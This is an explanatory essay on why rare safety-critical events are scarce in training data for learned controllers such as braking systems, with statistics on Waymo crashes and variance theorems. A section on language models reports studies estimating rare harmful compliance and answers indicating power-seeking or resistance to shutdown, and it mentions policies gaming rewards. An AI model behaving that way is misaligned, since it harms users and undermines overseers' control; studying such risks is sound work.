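# Rare safety-critical cases and unsafe responses to small input changes in learned controllers

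## What learned controllers, edge cases and input perturbations are

A learned controller is a program that turns measurements into actions, or recommended actions, using a rule learned from data. Such programs brake and steer cars, move robot arms, advise pilots how to avoid other aircraft and suggest treatments to doctors. The rule is called the controller's policy. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy as a mapping from states to actions, which can be deterministic (giving one action for each state) or stochastic (giving each possible action a probability). In many current controllers the mapping is a neural network, a function with a few hundred to many billions of parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

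A very simple car controller might receive two numbers, the distance to an obstacle ahead and the car's own speed, and return either "brake" or "continue". Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, studied a similar controller for highway driving that receives the positions and speeds of up to five cars, including its own. Its network scores braking, idling and accelerating, and the car takes the action with the highest score, or the slower one in a tie. Other controllers output a quantity instead of choosing from a list of actions. The emergency-braking system in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) computes a braking force directly from images as the car approaches a stopped vehicle.

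### How a controller learns

In imitation learning, an expert performs the task while a computer records what the expert observed and did. The expert is usually a human operator, though an older controller can play the part. The most direct version, behaviour cloning, treats the recordings as worked examples. Given N recorded pairs of an observation x and an action a, training searches for the parameters θ that make the average error smallest:

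minimise over θ: (1/N) · Σ ℓ(π_θ(x_i), a_i)

Here π_θ is the policy and ℓ is a penalty that grows as the policy's action departs from the recorded one. For the braking controller, the recordings might be a hundred hours of a careful driver's distances, speeds and pedal presses. The formula has no term for collisions. The controller brakes at 20 m because the driver braked at 20 m, and the recordings contain no action to copy for situations the driver never met.

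Reinforcement learning needs no expert. A designer writes a reward function, which gives each step a number (say, a small bonus for progress and a large penalty for a crash), and the controller improves by trial and error. At each step it observes the state, applies an action, and receives a reward and the next state. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total

E[ r_0 + γ·r_1 + γ²·r_2 + … ]

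where r_t is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, at most 1, sets how much later rewards count. Gammelli and colleagues list several difficulties with this method. The controller has to try unfamiliar actions to find out what they are worth, which on a real road could be expensive or dangerous. Rewards also arrive late: the penalty for a crash comes some seconds after the decision that made the crash unavoidable, and the algorithm has to work out which decision that was. And a policy can collect a high reward by behaviour the designer never wanted. The danger of exploring is a good reason to train driving controllers in a simulator, as Prebet and colleagues did, and then the simulator's own habits decide what the controller experiences.

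Both methods give the controller a training distribution, which is the range of situations in its training data and how often each occurs. Under imitation, the expert's behaviour shapes that distribution, so a careful driver supplies few near-collisions. Under reinforcement learning, the simulator and the policy at each stage of training shape it together. Deployment adds a further complication because each action changes the surroundings, and with them the next observation. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) puts this effect at the centre of its account of robotics.

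### Acting and recommending

Some controllers act on the world directly, such as a braking system that presses the brakes. Others recommend an action to a person, who can decline it. For example, a collision-avoidance advisory tells a pilot to climb, and a medical system proposes a dose. The person is a safeguard only if he or she has the time and information to notice a bad recommendation.

A person can also advise the machine. Koopman (2026), an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about thirty years, describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. A remote assistant in Michigan was asked whether the vehicle ahead of a robotaxi was a school bus with active signals, and answered no. The robotaxi acted on this answer and drove past a stopped school bus with its red lights and stop signs showing.

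### Rare, safety-critical, and outside the training distribution

An edge case is a situation at the extreme of the operating conditions, such as exceptionally thick fog, or an unusual combination of ordinary conditions. Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues (2024), in *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving*, give the example of moderate rain, a curved road, dense traffic and a sudden stop ahead, which are each unremarkable but together are rare and difficult. Some engineers keep the term "corner case" for combinations, though Rahmani and colleagues find that the literature often uses the two terms interchangeably. What counts as extreme depends on the system's operational design domain, the conditions its makers built it for. Rarity is also relative, since a situation that one driver meets once in a lifetime can occur every week across a large fleet.

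A safety-critical event is a situation in which the wrong action can cause serious harm. The survey *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) likewise defines a critical scenario by its risk of harm and does not require it to be unusual.

People often run rarity, danger and absence from the training data together. Each can occur without the other two:

- **Rare only.** A hot-air balloon has come down in a field well away from the road. Few drivers ever see this, and it calls for no response. If the developers put plenty of staged images of landed balloons into the training data, it is not outside the training distribution either. Rahmani and colleagues make a similar point about an odd object far from the drivable area, which is an anomaly but not an edge case.
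- **Safety-critical only.** A line of stationary cars waits at a red light. Every driver meets one daily and any reasonable data set is full of them, yet a car that fails to brake will hit the last in the line.
- **Outside the training distribution only.** People in heavy winter coats stand well back from the kerb, and the developers collected all their data in summer. The sight is common and harmless, but the controller has no examples of it.

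The winter coat example comes from Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. His team also once tested an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones. This gap in the training data becomes dangerous when someone in such clothing steps into the road.

Even ordinary situations can lie outside the training distribution. Koopman gives the example of training data that forms two clusters, one from dry roads and one from wet roads. A frozen or flooded road lies far from both. A damp road lies between them, and a controller might arbitrarily treat it as fully dry or fully wet. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, formalize this idea by defining a corner case as an observation x with correct label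 y whose probability under the training data is close to zero, P(x, y) ≈ 0. They point out that an earlier classification listed traffic jams as anomalies, although the automated driving systems that BMW and Daimler sold operated only in traffic jams. Under their definition, a situation stops being a corner case once developers add examples of it to the training data.

Koopman goes further and calls anything under-represented in training an edge case. By this definition, he says, a self-driving car that makes a mistake without an equipment fault has met one. This usefully challenges companies that dismiss an accident as a freak event. But the definition seems too broad, because it attributes every error to a shortage of data. The next two parts of the braking example show how a controller can also go wrong on inputs that its training data covered well.

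### A braking decision at 35 metres

Suppose the car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and its brakes slow it by 8 m/s every second. Stopping from speed v at deceleration b takes v²/(2b) metres, here 400/16 = 25 m. Suppose also that if the controller decides to continue, it cannot apply the brakes for another half a second. The car covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 m in that time, so it needs 25 + 10 = 35 m in total to stop.

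If the obstacle is 36 m away, the car can continue, because half a second later it will have 26 m left and need 25 m to stop. If the obstacle is 34 m away, the car must brake at once, because continuing for half a second would leave only 24 m and it would hit the obstacle at 4 m/s. Prebet and colleagues proved that a condition with the same structure is safe for a car following another. Their condition adds the distance the follower covers before its next decision, and assumes that the car in front brakes as hard as it can while the follower brakes only at its weakest guaranteed rate.

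So two inputs that differ by 2 m require opposite actions. An engineer who wants a safety margin can move the switching point from 35 m to 45 m but cannot remove it. Any controller that continues at 200 m and brakes at 30 m must switch somewhere in between, at a point called a decision boundary. A controller that always brakes never switches, but its vehicle cannot travel anywhere. Some changes of action between nearly identical inputs are therefore correct, and a test that counted every change as a fault would penalise good driving.

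### Input perturbations

An input perturbation is a small change to what the controller observes, whether from noise, a fault, the environment or an adversary. Write the true input as x = (distance, speed) and the observed one as x + δ. The usual size limit, written ε (epsilon), caps the largest change to any one input:

max over i of |δ_i| ≤ ε

With ε = 0.5 in the units above, the distance reading may be off by up to 0.5 m and the speed reading by up to 0.5 m/s, both at once. Using one number for both inputs makes sense only if their units are comparable. Controllers often rescale their inputs first, so the errors that a given ε allows depend on the scale. The specification that Prebet and colleagues worked from divides positions by five times the top speed and speeds by twice the top speed. If the top speed were 40 m/s, an ε of 0.01 on that scale would allow errors of 2 m in position and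 0.8 m/s in speed.

Perturbations within (and sometimes beyond) such a limit come from quite different sources.

**Random noise** is the scatter in a sensor's readings. It is unrelated to the controller's weaknesses, and averaging a few readings removes much of it.

**Natural variation** comes from the surroundings and the equipment: fog, rain, an over-exposed camera image, a patch of faulty pixels. It can shift many inputs in the same direction and last for an hour, so averaging does little to remove it. It may not stay within a small ε, since fog alters nearly every pixel of an image. Schmidt and colleagues count weather and pixel faults among their corner cases when the training data lack them, so fog can both perturb the input and move it outside the training distribution.

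**A worst-case perturbation** is the change within the limit that most harms the controller's decision. An attacker might search for it. A tester might too, because if the action stays safe under the worst case, it stays safe under every other perturbation within the limit. However, the worst case may be very unlikely to occur by chance.

The braking example shows the difference between random noise and a worst-case perturbation. Suppose the controller applies the stopping rule perfectly, the obstacle is 33.3 m away and the car is travelling at 20 m/s, so it should brake. If the distance reads half a metre too long, the controller still brakes. It also brakes if the speed reads half a metre per second too low, because the rule then requires about 33.5 m and the sensor reports 33.3 m. If both errors occur together, the sensor reports 33.8 m while the rule requires only 33.5 m, so the controller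 doesn't brake and the car hits the obstacle. Random noise would seldom produce that pair of errors, but a search for the worst case would find it directly.

The input was close to the switching point. A reading of 33.8 m is sometimes correct and sometimes wrong, and the controller cannot distinguish the two cases from the numbers alone, so the rule itself was not at fault. Keeping extra distance protects against such errors.

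### The two failures

A learned controller has no stopping rule written into it, only whatever approximation training produced, and that approximation can fail in two further ways.

One problem is that a controller may have little or no training data on safety-critical situations. Prebet and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a network that performed flawlessly in its own simulator. They then used a verification tool to search for situations in which it chose an unsafe action, and ran the simulator from those situations. This produced 538 crashes, all of which braking would have avoided. When they made the car in front brake hard and gave the network's car only its weakest braking, it crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs, all from starting points at which a safe controller could have avoided a collision. They think the main cause is that cars in the training simulator hardly ever braked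 hard, so the network had almost no experience of responding to emergency stops. The lack of emergency stops may not account for all of the crashes, because they also suspect two other causes: the simulator always granted full braking power, and training covered a narrow range of starting situations.

The other failure is too strong a response to a small change in input. For example, at 20 m/s the braking controller might output "brake" at 20.0 m, "continue" at 20.3 m and "brake" again at 20.6 m. The car needs 35 m to stop, so it should brake at all three distances. A sensor error of 30 cm is enough to trigger the wrong output, even if the training data holds hundreds of examples on either side of 20.3 m.

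## Why safety-critical events are rare in recorded data

Recordings of real traffic contain few emergencies, as did the simulator that Prebet and colleagues used. Emergencies are rare in these recordings for several reasons, and collecting more of the same data adds examples only slowly.

### Low base rates

Most driving is uneventful. In the United States in 2013, there were 190 reported crashes, 77 reported injuries and 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven, according to the RAND report *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016). *Driving Risk Assessment Based on High-frequency, High-resolution Telematics Data* (Guo, Qian and Shi, 2022) puts the average for a single driver at one police-reportable crash every 30 years and one fatal crash every 5,000 years.

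Even recording many drivers yields few crashes. Guo and colleagues cite a large American study that recorded more than a million hours of everyday driving and captured only about 2,000 crashes. If each crash lasted five seconds, all of them together would fill less than three of those hours. The images from which a car learns to recognise objects are similarly imbalanced. Liu and Feng (2024) write in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that the common classes often outnumber the rare ones by more than a million to one.

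### Conditions that have to coincide

Many dangerous situations arise only when several ordinary conditions coincide. Suppose a situation requires five conditions, each present 1% of the time, and suppose they are independent, so that the presence of one does not affect the chance of the others. The probability that all five are present at a given moment is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻¹⁰

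or once in ten billion moments. If a moment is one second, that is once in about 317 years of non-stop driving. Liu and Feng use the phrase "curse of rarity" for this compounding of rare events with a large number of variables.

Real conditions are seldom independent, and then the multiplication needs conditional probabilities:

P(A and B) = P(A) · P(B given A)

Driving conditions can be correlated. Rain, for example, makes a wet road nearly certain and poor visibility more likely. Suppose each of the five conditions is present 1% of the time, but once the first is present, each further one has a 50% chance of being present too. All five then coincide with probability 0.01 × 0.5⁴ = 0.000625, or about once in 1,600 moments, which is about six million times as often as if they were independent. Correlation can also make a combination rarer. Heavy congestion and high speed seldom occur together,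 and roads don't ice over in a heatwave. For five conditions at 1% each, the true frequency of all five together could be anything from zero to 1%. A developer who multiplies the five frequencies could therefore be wrong by a factor of millions. The direct way to check is to count the moments when all five occurred, but the recordings lack such moments.

A controller's most dangerous errors are also rare. Liu and Feng note that misreading an object in one camera frame may do little harm, while misreading it in a run of frames can be dangerous, and that such runs are much rarer than single errors. But consecutive frames look nearly alike, so whatever caused an error in one frame will probably cause another in the next. Multiplying single-frame error rates would therefore greatly underestimate how often long runs of errors occur.

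The ten-billion figure also refers to one particular combination. If a hundred independent conditions matter, each present 1% of the time, five or more of them coincide in about one moment in 290. There are about 75 million ways to choose five of the hundred, so a car would often meet unusual combinations but rarely meet the same one twice.

### Good operators stay out of danger

In the braking example, the car needs 35 m to stop from 20 m/s, but a careful driver might start slowing down 70 m from the obstacle. That driver's recordings could easily contain no moment at 20 m/s with an obstacle 30 m ahead. Avoiding such states is part of an expert's skill, so expert recordings may lack the recoveries that a learner most needs to see.

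Liu and Feng point out that as a system becomes safer, it produces fewer safety-critical events that developers can use to improve it further. Near-collisions in recordings of human driving probably come disproportionately from worse drivers, whose reactions a developer may not want the controller to copy.

Kalra and Paddock describe how road tests of automated cars usually have a trained operator behind the wheel, who takes over when a failure looks imminent. This protects the public, but the recording then shows the operator's recovery instead of the outcome of the controller's own decision. Engineers can only estimate afterwards whether the car would have crashed without the intervention.

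### Events lost in recording and labelling

Some events never reach a data set. Near misses normally go unreported, as do many crashes. The driverless taxi company Waymo cites US government estimates that police receive no report of 32% of injury crashes and at least 60% of crashes that damage only property.

Vehicle sensors can capture events that the police miss, but someone still has to find the important seconds among thousands of hours of recordings. A common method is to keep only the moments when braking or swerving exceeds a threshold, which Guo and colleagues note that researchers set differently for different purposes. This method finds emergency stops well but misses dangerous moments when nobody brakes or swerves hard, such as when a driver looking at a phone passes a cyclist with 20 cm to spare.

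Crash labels are also incomplete. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if the police report lists an incapacitating injury or a death, and it marks the case "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. Its comparison with human drivers leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, which makes the comparison fairer because police data don't count such vehicles either. But this would also exclude valuable examples for studying bad decisions, such as a robotaxi swerving and causing two other cars to collide.

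Reporting rules can also increase the number of events in a data set. American companies must report any contact that allegedly causes damage, however slight. In 41% of the single-vehicle and vehicle-to-vehicle crashes that Waymo reported, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. Crash counts from these reports measure something quite different from crash counts in police records.

### Events that nobody may stage

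Developers cannot stage real emergencies to collect the missing data. No one may send a child into the road to record how a car responds, and a hospital may not withhold treatment to record how patients deteriorate for training a medical system. Dummies on a closed track and simulated patients are safer, but they differ from real pedestrians and patients, and a controller may learn those differences.

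In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) raise a similar concern about AI systems in general, that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even during an evaluation. The concern seems strongest for systems that can act outside the test. Harmful text that stays in a laboratory is less of a problem, and some researchers do provoke it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that alters a language model to produce harmful answers more often, then corrects for the alteration to estimate how often the original model would produce them.

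### Three crashes in 271 million miles

Waymo's record shows how few serious events even a very large data set can contain. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in five metropolitan areas. By the company's comparison, they had 95% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or 55 fewer. These two figures imply the number of crashes. Let B be the number that human drivers would have had and W the number that Waymo's cars had. Waymo gives the reduction more exactly as 94.82%, so

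B − W = 55 and W = 0.0518 · B

which gives B ≈ 58 and W ≈ 3. The rates and reductions for individual cities lead to the same total: one crash in Phoenix, two in San Francisco and none in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta.

Luck can't plausibly explain so large a difference. With three crashes observed, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, and even 8.8 is 85% below the human figure of 58. Differences in driving conditions are harder to rule out. Waymo adjusts the human figure for the parts of each city where its cars drive, but lacks the data to adjust for the time of day. The comparison excludes freeways, and these cities get very little snow. Quartz (2026) also reports analysts' objection that the cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance. The 95% difference is therefore good evidence about those roads but much weaker evidence about others.

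But three crashes provide very few examples, and even fewer may reveal a bad decision by the controller, because Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault. The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes up to mid-2025, using a broader definition of "serious" than an incapacitating injury. The crash it judged to be arguably the most clearly Waymo's fault was one in Austin in which a front wheel came off, a failure that a better driving policy would not have prevented.

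Further examples also arrive slowly. *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) gives the company's figures to the end of March 2026. The 94% reduction equals 45 fewer serious crashes, which again works out to three crashes. So unless Waymo has since reclassified a case, the next 50 million miles added no serious crashes.

### The rule of three

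Fifty million miles without a serious crash do not show that the rate is zero. Statisticians have a quick way to work out how high it could still be. Let p be the probability of an event in each of n independent trials. The probability of seeing no event in any of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

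n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.00

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the "rule of three". For 50 million miles without a serious crash, it gives an upper limit of 6 serious crashes per 100 million miles, compared with about 21 for human drivers. Choosing a crash-free stretch after the fact makes the fleet look safer than it is, so the whole record, with its three crashes, is a fairer basis. The "95%" means that if many testers used this method, the true rate would be above the limit they calculated at most 5% of the time.

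Kalra and Paddock asked how many miles a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that its fatality rate is no higher than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. They used the exact version of the formula,

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

with confidence C = 0.95 and a probability R = 1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ of completing a mile without a death. The answer is 275 million miles, and the rule of three gives the same figure: 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. Because injuries are much more common, the same fleet could reach the corresponding figure for reported injuries, 3.9 million miles, in two months.

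Waymo's total is now just short of 275 million miles, but this does not show that the company has nearly proved its cars less deadly than human drivers. The calculation requires a record with no deaths, and Waymo publishes deaths and serious injuries as a single category. The company says it does not yet have enough miles to compare deaths separately. The figure of 1.09 is also a national average for every kind of road and vehicle, including motorcycles, whereas Waymo's comparison covers passenger cars on city streets.

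The rule of three also assumes that p stays the same across trials. Waymo's controller changes with each software release, and the company pools the miles from all releases because smaller groups would give less certain results. A limit based on the pooled miles describes an average of past controllers. The latest release could be better or worse than that average, and any release could do worse in a city with harsh winters.

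### What changes when events occur

Kalra and Paddock call 275 million miles a lower bound because they expect automated cars to have some fatal crashes. Each death raises the upper limit and therefore the distance needed. The table extends the calculation with the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare, independent events.

| Deaths so far | 95% upper limit on the rate | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
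| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.0/n | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 711 million |

Measuring the fatality rate takes much more driving than showing that it is below a given limit. After x deaths, the uncertainty in the estimated rate is about 1.96/√x of the estimate, so reducing it to 20% requires data on (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet with the same fatality rate as human drivers would drive 8.8 billion miles before that many deaths occurred.

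Showing that a fleet is somewhat safer than human drivers is also slow. If the human rate is H and the fleet's true rate is λ, the distance needed is

n = λ · ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²

Here 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence, and 0.842 gives a safer fleet an 80% chance of passing the test. A fleet that is 20% safer would need to drive 11 billion miles. Dropping the 0.842 reduces this to 5 billion, but then the fleet has only an even chance of passing. Because the difference between the two rates is squared, smaller improvements take far more miles to demonstrate. Kalra and Paddock calculate 215 billion miles for a 5% improvement.

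Waymo's result is consistent with their pessimism because the human rate of serious crashes in Waymo's cities is about 20 times the national death rate, and Waymo's reduction is 95% rather than the 20% they considered. A fleet with no serious crashes could have shown that it was below that human rate after about 14 million miles.

### Extrapolating from milder events

Testers may not need to wait for deaths to estimate the rate of severe crashes. Minor crashes and near misses are far more common, and if they rise and fall with the severe ones, a tester can measure the mild rate and extrapolate. There is some support for this in research cited by Guo and colleagues, in which hard braking, sharp swerves and similar manoeuvres predicted crashes among teenage drivers.

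Waymo's figures allow a rough test of whether the human ratio of injury crashes to serious crashes applies to its cars. The human benchmark has 3.77 crashes with any injury per million miles and 0.21 serious ones, a ratio of about 18 to 1. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, about 180 in total. At the human ratio, about ten of these would have been serious, but only about three were. If the expected number were ten, a count that low would occur only about one time in a hundred.

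The likely reason is that Waymo's cars have a different mix of crashes. Compared with human drivers, they had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and on city streets they probably cause fewer severe injuries than collisions at intersections. Here the extrapolation was too pessimistic. It could be too optimistic for a controller that rarely scrapes another car but occasionally fails to detect a lorry across its path. The ratio of mild to severe events depends on the controller, so it cannot be estimated from human data.

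### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Language models have a similar problem on a larger scale. Developers typically test them on hundreds or thousands of queries, while users send billions a day. Schwarzer and Niekum describe a model that wrongly complies with one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably include no such prompt, but a deployment of ten billion would include about a hundred. By the rule of three, a test of a million prompts with no failures is consistent with a failure rate of up to three in a million, or 30,000 failures in that deployment.

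In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues tried to learn more from tests that find no failures. Most of them work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. A language model's output is partly random, so a query that it refuses today may succeed on the thousandth attempt. They therefore measured the probability p that the model's answer to each query shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability indicates how dangerous a query is even if no bad answer appears during the test.

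They then looked at how quickly the highest probabilities rise as the number of queries grows. They converted each p to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

and assumed that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the fraction of queries scoring above ψ falls along a straight line. They fitted this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it to the size of the deployment.

For example, suppose one query in a hundred has a p of at least 0.1%, and one in a thousand has a p of at least 1%. On a line through those two points, −log p shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in queries. The forecast p is then about 4.6% for the worst query in 10,000 and about 13% for the worst in 100,000.

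To test the forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances and measured how likely four models were to give particular harmful instructions. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low, which is the more dangerous error, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large, but most of the probabilities were tiny and the average absolute error was below 0.02. The method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being switched off, with an average absolute error of 0.05, compared with 0.12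 for the simpler method.

These results assume that the line stays straight well beyond the test data and that the test queries come from the same distribution as the deployment queries. Jones and colleagues checked the first assumption only for deployments up to a thousand times the size of the test. On the second, they acknowledge that real attackers adapt to the model and that users find new applications for it.

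Schwarzer and Niekum found that the method can fail badly on real prompts. Using prompts that users had sent to a chatbot and that were labelled "toxic", they forecast the highest probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60, even though the simulated deployment was only about eight times the size of the test. According to their analysis, a forecast can be too low because the line curves upwards beyond the test data or because the deployment contains a rare kind of input that the test set lacks.

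A missing kind of input is also the more serious problem for a driving controller. Any number of near misses on dry roads may provide very little information about how it behaves on ice, and fitting a better curve to the dry-road data would not help. Schwarzer and Niekum propose retraining the model so that its worst failures follow the line used to forecast them. This cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, a password game and a small grid world with traps. Their procedure repeatedly splits a large training set into a small pretend test and a large pretend deployment, so it can prepare the model only for rare inputs that someone has already collected.

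## What rarity does to training

A controller may learn little from emergencies even when its training data contains some. Suppose developers record a million moments of driving, of which ten require braking. A controller that never brakes chooses the right action 99.999% of the time but fails in every emergency. Those ten failures barely change the average error that behaviour cloning minimises.

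*Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) describes the same problem in robots that learn multi-part tasks from human demonstrations. It proves that weighting all recorded moments equally leads to policies that concentrate on the behaviours people demonstrate most, and warns that robots may fail to learn the less frequent ones.

The imbalance matters from the first step of training. Suppose the braking controller starts by giving "brake" a probability of 50% at every moment. The usual loss for choosing between actions is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the controller gives the correct action. Under this loss, each ordinary moment pushes the braking score down by 0.5 and each emergency pushes it up by 0.5. Over the million moments, the pushes total 499,995 down and 5 up. If the controller could learn only a single score for all situations,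 the pushes would balance when the probability of braking reached 10 in a million. To do better, it must learn from ten examples which inputs require braking.

### The curse of rarity as a theorem

These pushes are gradients, the rates at which the training objective changes as each parameter changes. Computing them over all the data at every step would be slow, so training estimates them from a random batch of examples. If the estimates are very noisy, many steps go in the wrong direction. Liu and Feng support their phrase "curse of rarity" with a theorem that compares the noise in two such estimates.

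Let Y be the gradient from one randomly drawn example X, for a single parameter, and let μ be its average. Critical events (B) have probability p, and all other examples (A) are common. The indicator I_B is 1 for a critical example and 0 for a common one, and I_A is the reverse. For a batch of n examples, the two estimates are

ordinary: (1/n) · Σ Y_i

critical-only: (1/n) · Σ Y_i · I_B(X_i)

The critical-only estimate replaces the gradient of each common example with zero but still divides by n. The theorem has two conditions:

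E[Y · I_A] = 0

E[Y² · I_B] = p · E[Y²]

The zero-mean condition requires the gradients of common examples to average to zero. The equal-size condition requires the average squared gradient to be as large for critical examples as for all examples. The proof has three steps.

1. Split the average into two parts: μ = E[Y · I_A] + E[Y · I_B]. The first part is zero, so both estimates have the same average, μ.
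2. The variance of the critical-only estimate, per example, is E[Y² · I_B] − μ². By the equal-size condition, this equals p · E[Y²] − μ².
3. Since p is at most 1, p · E[Y²] − μ² ≤ p · (E[Y²] − μ²). The bracket on the right is the variance of the ordinary estimate, per example.

It follows that

variance of ordinary estimate ≥ (1/p) × variance of critical-only estimate

If 10 moments in a million are critical, 1/p is 100,000. Liu and Feng describe the variance as growing exponentially with rarity, but they define rarity as r = −log₁₀ p, so their factor of 10^r equals 1/p. If an event becomes ten times rarer, r rises by one and the factor rises tenfold. In a 2022 draft, they wrote the factor directly as one over the proportion of critical events.

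### When common data contribute nothing

The zero-mean condition is most plausible in reinforcement learning. In many of its methods, an example's gradient is the reward that followed an action, multiplied by the gradient of the logarithm of that action's probability. Suppose a car is alone on a straight road, and drifting 5 cm to the left or right has no effect on later rewards. The average gradient over the possible actions is then exactly zero, because their probabilities always add up to 1. Individual gradients are still nonzero, and if the car crashes a minute later, the penalty also counts against the harmless drift. Leaving such moments out of training removes this noise without losing any useful signal.

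Liu and Feng give a similar example from safety testing, where a program can learn to make the surrounding cars behave dangerously. Ordinary moments usually contain no information about how to do this.

The theorem fits supervised learning, such as behaviour cloning, less well. At the start of training, the gradients from ordinary moments in the braking data all point in the same direction, so the zero-mean condition fails badly. A controller trained only on the ten emergencies would learn to brake all the time. Once the controller handles ordinary moments well, their gradients shrink and the zero-mean condition nearly holds, but the equal-size condition then fails because the large gradients come almost entirely from critical examples. If every common gradient is zero, the two estimates are identical and leaving out the common data has no benefit.

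Liu and Feng defend the equal-size condition mainly for the beginning of training, when the random initial parameters make gradients roughly independent of the type of event. So in supervised learning, the two conditions tend to hold at different times. Liu and Feng add that neither condition has to hold exactly, and that the variance still rises sharply with rarity if common data contribute far less than critical data. This seems right, but the factor of 1/p is then only a rough guide.

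The theorem also does not specify which events count as critical. In their draft, Liu and Feng argue that a controller must learn both from crashes and from near misses in which it acted well. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) argues similarly that near misses help predict crashes. It uses Fisher information, a measure of how precisely data can determine an unknown quantity, to argue that near misses add information without requiring more crashes.

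### Why leaving out common data is not enough

Even if the zero-mean condition holds exactly, the critical-only estimate remains very noisy. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that for any two random quantities U and V,

(E[U · V])² ≤ E[U²] · E[V²]

Take U = Y · I_B and V = I_B. Because I_B is always 0 or 1, squaring it changes nothing, so

μ² = (E[Y · I_B])² ≤ E[Y² · I_B] · p

Dividing by p gives E[Y² · I_B] ≥ μ²/p. Subtracting μ² from both sides gives

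variance of critical-only estimate, per example ≥ μ²(1 − p)/p

For p = 10⁻⁵, the standard deviation per example is at least 316 times μ. Averaging over n examples divides it by √n, so reducing the standard error to 10% of μ takes at least 10 million examples, of which about 100 would be critical. If the equal-size condition also holds, the ordinary estimate requires at least a trillion examples.

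This noise arises because few batches contain a critical event. With 1,000 examples per batch, about 99% of batches contain none, so their critical-only estimate is zero. Nearly all the rest contain exactly one, which typically makes the estimate about 100 times too large. The estimates are correct on average, but the estimate at any individual step is rarely close to the true value.

The remedy is to draw critical events more often. Suppose they make up a fraction q of the examples drawn, and training multiplies each of their gradients by the importance weight p/q to keep the average correct. The lower limit on the variance becomes μ²(1 − q)/q. At q = 1/2 the standard deviation can be as small as μ, and 100 examples could achieve the accuracy that previously took 10 million. That is the best case, in which all critical events have the same gradient, but even a much worse case would be a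 large improvement. (Liu and Feng's earlier work on dense reinforcement learning, which trains on critical moments, also aims to reduce this variance.)

A simulator can generate new critical events as often as needed for training, while a data set with ten emergencies can only repeat those ten.

### Reweighting and resampling

Developers with a fixed data set usually reweight or resample it. Reweighting multiplies the loss on each example by a weight, typically one divided by the frequency of its class. In the braking data, each emergency would count as much as 99,999 ordinary moments, and a controller that never brakes would score 50% instead of 99.999%. Unlike the importance weights p/q, which preserve the training objective, these class weights are meant to change it.

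Resampling changes how often training uses each example. Oversampling repeats the rare examples, which has the same average effect as reweighting but spreads the rare examples more evenly across batches. Undersampling discards common examples. Cutting the braking data to equal numbers of rare and common examples would leave 20 moments out of a million, far too few to learn to drive from.

None of these methods adds information about emergencies. If emergencies fill half of each batch of 256, each of the ten emergencies appears about 13 times per batch. A network with millions of parameters can easily learn to recognise ten scenes by incidental details. If all ten happened at dusk, the controller may learn to brake at dusk. If one of the ten has the wrong label, that mislabelled example counts as much in training as 99,999 ordinary moments.

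Good results on the ten training examples would also prove little. Even if the controller braked correctly in ten new emergencies, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate would be about 26%, by the exact formula behind the rule of three. Success in the ten emergencies it trained on is much weaker evidence.

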